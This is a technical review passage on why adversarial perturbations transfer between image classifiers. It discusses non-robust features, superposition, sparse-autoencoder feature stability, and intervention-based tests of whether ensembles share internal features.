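*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger patterns that people recognise, rather than to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. The paper calls such features entangled with robust ones. For example, a cat's whiskers could be a fragile cue for "cat" even though the whole animal is a robust one. The paper also distinguishes features from patterns, which others often conflate. A feature is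 a unit in the last layer before the class scores, while a pattern is a set of images, such as all images that contain a stop sign.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained networks to rely on non-robust features and tested them on images in which only robust features should be useful. They made training sets like D_rand, which uses random targets, and D_det, which chooses targets by a fixed rule. They rebuilt the test images with the method that Ilyas and colleagues used for their robust dataset, which matches the activations of an adversarially trained network. They repeated this with networks trained to resist changes of different lengths ε. ImageNet-9 is a version of Restricted ImageNet with smaller images.

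| Dataset | Labels in training | Normal test images | Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 94.1% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random target | 46.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed rule | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | True | 94.8% | 76.3% | 54.6% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random target | 49.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
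| ImageNet-9 | Fixed rule | 38.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The fixed-rule rows are the better test because they rule out leakage of robust features. Without entanglement, accuracy on the rebuilt images should fall below chance in these rows. The last two columns are more informative than the ε = 1/16 column because the training perturbations, with lengths of up to 0.5, could reverse features that are robust only to changes of up to 1/16.

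By this standard, the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak, because the networks scored only three or four percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing. The ImageNet-9 evidence is more convincing, because those networks scored about twice the 11% expected from guessing. Both results still depend on the rebuilt images containing nothing useful except the robust network's features.

Crawford and colleagues cite this work to explain why robust datasets don't produce robust networks. It also limits what we can conclude from a high score. Every network in the ensemble may respond when an attacker changes the whiskers, but the score would be the same if the attacker had changed a meaningless artefact that all the networks use.

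### Attacks made on slightly robust networks

Springer and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images using ordinary networks and very slightly robust ones. A separately trained ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt with an ordinary network. Its accuracy peaked at 83.7% on images rebuilt with a slightly robust network (ε = 1/32). So an image can closely match a cat in the last layer of one ordinary network, and another ordinary network that is about as accurate on photographs can still fail to classify it as a cat. Features that withstand even a tiny perturbation appear to be much more widely shared across networks.

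If so, attacks on slightly robust networks should transfer better. The researchers attacked ResNet-50 networks with perturbations of length up to 2, then tested those perturbations on ordinary networks with six other designs. For untargeted attacks, the benefit was small and peaked near ε = 1/16, and too much robustness reduced transfer again. For targeted attacks, perturbations made on an ordinary network mostly failed to produce the target class in the other networks, while those made on a network with ε near 1/16 succeeded far more often.

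The explanation under the linear model is similar if light adversarial training shortens the private part of a network's gradient. The finding also supports Crawford and colleagues' result that adversarially trained networks have fewer low-scoring attacks, and it has the advantage that the target networks stayed the same. But an attack on a robust network has to act on features that resist small changes, so it may transfer better because it partly changed robust features.

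### Features that depend on the learning method

Networks can also share a feature because they learned in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this with images built to contain only non-robust features. It uses these images to train an encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, and then fits a linear classifier to the encoder's outputs. Relative usefulness is the accuracy of this classifier divided by the accuracy achieved with ordinary training images.

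Non-robust features were much less useful outside ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, as described earlier. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, their relative usefulness was 0.645 for supervised learning and 0.141 for a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images. Robust features scored 0.880 for supervised learning and 0.861 for the diffusion model.

The reverse experiment extracted non-robust features from encoders trained without labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image, and masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%.

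| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set worked best for the method it came from, although the advantage for masked images was tiny. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks with three different architectures, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method and not "real" features.

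That conclusion goes further than the results support. Labels reward a supervised network for using a faint pattern that predicts the class. An encoder trained without labels gets no such reward, because a much more visible object dominates the image it has to reconstruct or recognise, so it may fail to represent the pattern. The results do suggest that the same perturbation could score much lower on an ensemble that included other learning methods.

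### Superposition as an internal explanation

Gorton and Lewis make a claim about activations themselves. They argue that attacks exploit superposition, and they tested this first in toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition indirectly, by varying how often each input feature was zero, because a model represents more features when each one occurs less often. They trained 30 models in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Since each learned feature's direction has a length of about 1, the sum of the squared weights roughly equals the number of learned features. Dividing this by the 20 hidden units gives the number of features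 per dimension.

They then perturbed each input by 10% of the average input length and measured the reconstruction error relative to a model without superposition. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 when the attack was designed against individual output features. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

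Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which could affect robustness in other ways. Gorton and Lewis expect this to weaken the trend, because rarer features leave an attacker fewer active outputs to work through. Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the same data and training on both clean and perturbed inputs. This adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, but the resulting models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The way features overlap seems to matter as well as their number, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' finding that attacks depend on how features are arranged.

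Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the cause. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

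They also counted the active directions for clean and perturbed images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. In earlier layers, PGD raised it by 12–39%. They would expect this if attacks make small changes to many overlapping features. But autoencoders may also need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation, so the same count for random noise of equal size would be a useful comparison.

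Gorton and Lewis believe that superposition could explain all the main facts about adversarial examples, including transfer and retraining. The explanation of transfer is better supported because Stevinson and colleagues tested it in their synthetic task. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but don't test, that retraining works because a perturbation combines parts of many useful computations that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn something useful from it. If this is correct, retraining should work less well when the new network arranges its features differently from the attacked one, for example because its layers are much wider.

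A high ensemble score can't distinguish superposition from the original non-robust features explanation, because interference shared across the models and a fragile pattern shared across them would both produce a high score.

### A high score doesn't identify the internal feature

In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer before the class scores has 2,048 activations. The network multiplies them by a matrix to get ten class scores, and softmax depends only on the nine differences between those scores. So even if we knew exactly how a perturbation changed one network's output, we would know at most nine combinations of the 2,048 changes, and the other 2,039 dimensions could have changed in any way. A shift from "cat" to "dog" could come from stronger evidence for a dog's fur, weaker evidence for a cat's ears or interference from an unrelated feature. Averaging over an ensemble removes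 more information.

It's also hard to say when two networks have the same internal feature. Suppose that one network has activations h and final weights W, and another has activations Rh and final weights WRᵀ, where R is a rotation. Then

$$(WR^{\top})(Rh)=Wh,$$

so the networks give identical outputs for every image, although no single unit in one need match a unit in the other. This difference is harmless because the same information is present in both. But networks with similar accuracy can also differ in more important ways, as in Springer and colleagues' finding that one ordinary network correctly classified only 58.3% of the images rebuilt to match another's activations.

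Sparse autoencoders might seem to solve the matching problem by finding the "true" features in each network. However, an autoencoder can find different features even when the network stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders trained from different seeds on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The share was higher for smaller language models and smaller autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a similar effect of size:

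| Features in each autoencoder | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

These percentages depend on the rule for matching features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common rule, which computes the cosine between every pair of directions from two autoencoders, finds the best one-to-one pairing, and counts a feature as shared only if the cosine for its pair is above 0.7. The strict version applies this test to both the directions that detect features and those that rebuild the activations, and requires the two pairings to agree.

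The disagreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an autoencoder trained from another seed. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions, while the unstable ones each had little effect. In a synthetic test, autoencoders from different seeds could recover the same small group of dimensions but divide it into individual features differently. It may therefore be safer to claim that a perturbation moved activations within a group of dimensions than to claim that it changed a particular feature.

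All of these studies compare autoencoders, not separately trained image classifiers under attack. They show how uncertain the names of internal features are, even before we compare the members of an ensemble.

### A low score can hide a shared change

Softmax outputs barely change when a network is very confident. Suppose that in the two-class linear model, the ensemble's g is 8 on clean images of the source class and −8 on clean images of the other. A perturbation that lowers g from 8 to 4.8 through a shared feature moves the ensemble a fifth of the way to the other class. But its probability for the source class falls only from 0.9997 to 0.992, and the ensemble score is 0.003 using divergences or 0.06 using distances. In the earlier example, where g was 3 and −3 on clean images, moving a fifth of the way gave 0.03 or 0.16. The normaliser doesn't correct for this because it compares clean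 images of the two classes, which doesn't measure how little the outputs change near the source.

A perturbation may also change a model's representation of an image greatly but have little effect on the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* includes an attack designed only to move an encoder's representation as far as possible from the original, regardless of the classification. This attack reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 33.2%, so about a third of the images were still classified correctly. Attacking the classification directly reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

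Features can also cancel each other, as in the earlier example of four classes stored in two numbers. A low score therefore shows only that the ensemble's prediction hardly changed, and shared internal features may still have changed.

### Testing a claim about internal features

The most direct addition to the score is a comparison of activations. Engstrom and colleagues used a measure that resembles the ensemble score but applies to a layer f of one network:

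$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'}\lVert f(x')-f(x_1)\rVert_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2\big]}.$$

The numerator is the largest change an attacker can cause in the layer within the budget, and the denominator is the layer's typical difference between two clean images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. Looking only at outputs would have missed this, because the predictions of VGG and AlexNet were not much more robust than those of ordinary ResNets.

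R(f) measures how far a layer can move but not in which direction. To test for a particular feature, such as whiskers, researchers could collect clean images with and without it and compute the difference dᵢ between the average activations of the two groups in each network i. The shift caused by a perturbation along that direction is

$$s_i=\frac{\big(h_i(x_{adv})-h_i(x_{src})\big)\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}.$$

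A value of 1 means that the activations moved as far as the average gap between images with and without whiskers. Because each network has its own dᵢ, individual units don't need to be matched across networks, and rotating a network's activations leaves sᵢ unchanged. Random noise of the same size as the perturbation would provide a baseline. The two groups of images should be alike in other respects, or dᵢ might represent something else, such as the difference between cats and dogs.

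Movement along a direction still doesn't prove that the network used it. For that, researchers need to intervene. If v is the direction scaled to length 1 and Δh is the change in activations, they can remove only the movement along v,

$$h_{new}=h_{adv}-(v\cdot\Delta h)\,v,$$

and run the remaining layers. If the prediction returns to "cat", the attack needed that movement. Adding the same movement to the clean image's activations tests whether it is enough on its own to produce "dog". Removing equally large movements in other directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

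Superposition makes the result harder to interpret. If another feature's direction u has a cosine of 0.6 with v, removing a movement of 1 along v also changes the reading for u by 0.6. The experimenter could then mistake the other feature's effect for an effect of whiskers. Testing several overlapping directions separately and together would help tell their effects apart.

Claiming that the networks share features requires running the same intervention on every member of the ensemble, not only on the attacked network. Neither Crawford and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis combine ensemble scores with such interventions. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result, assuming that the other networks move towards the attacker's target whenever the score is high.

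| Ensemble score | Movement along the direction in the other networks | Effect of removing it there | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Prediction returns to the source class | The networks share this feature, and the attack works through it |
| High | Large | Little change | The feature moved, but the attack doesn't depend on it |
| High | Close to that of random noise | Little change | The attack works through something else |
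| Low | Large | Little change | A shared feature moved without affecting the outputs much |
| Low | Close to that of random noise | Little change | No sign of this feature, though others may have moved |
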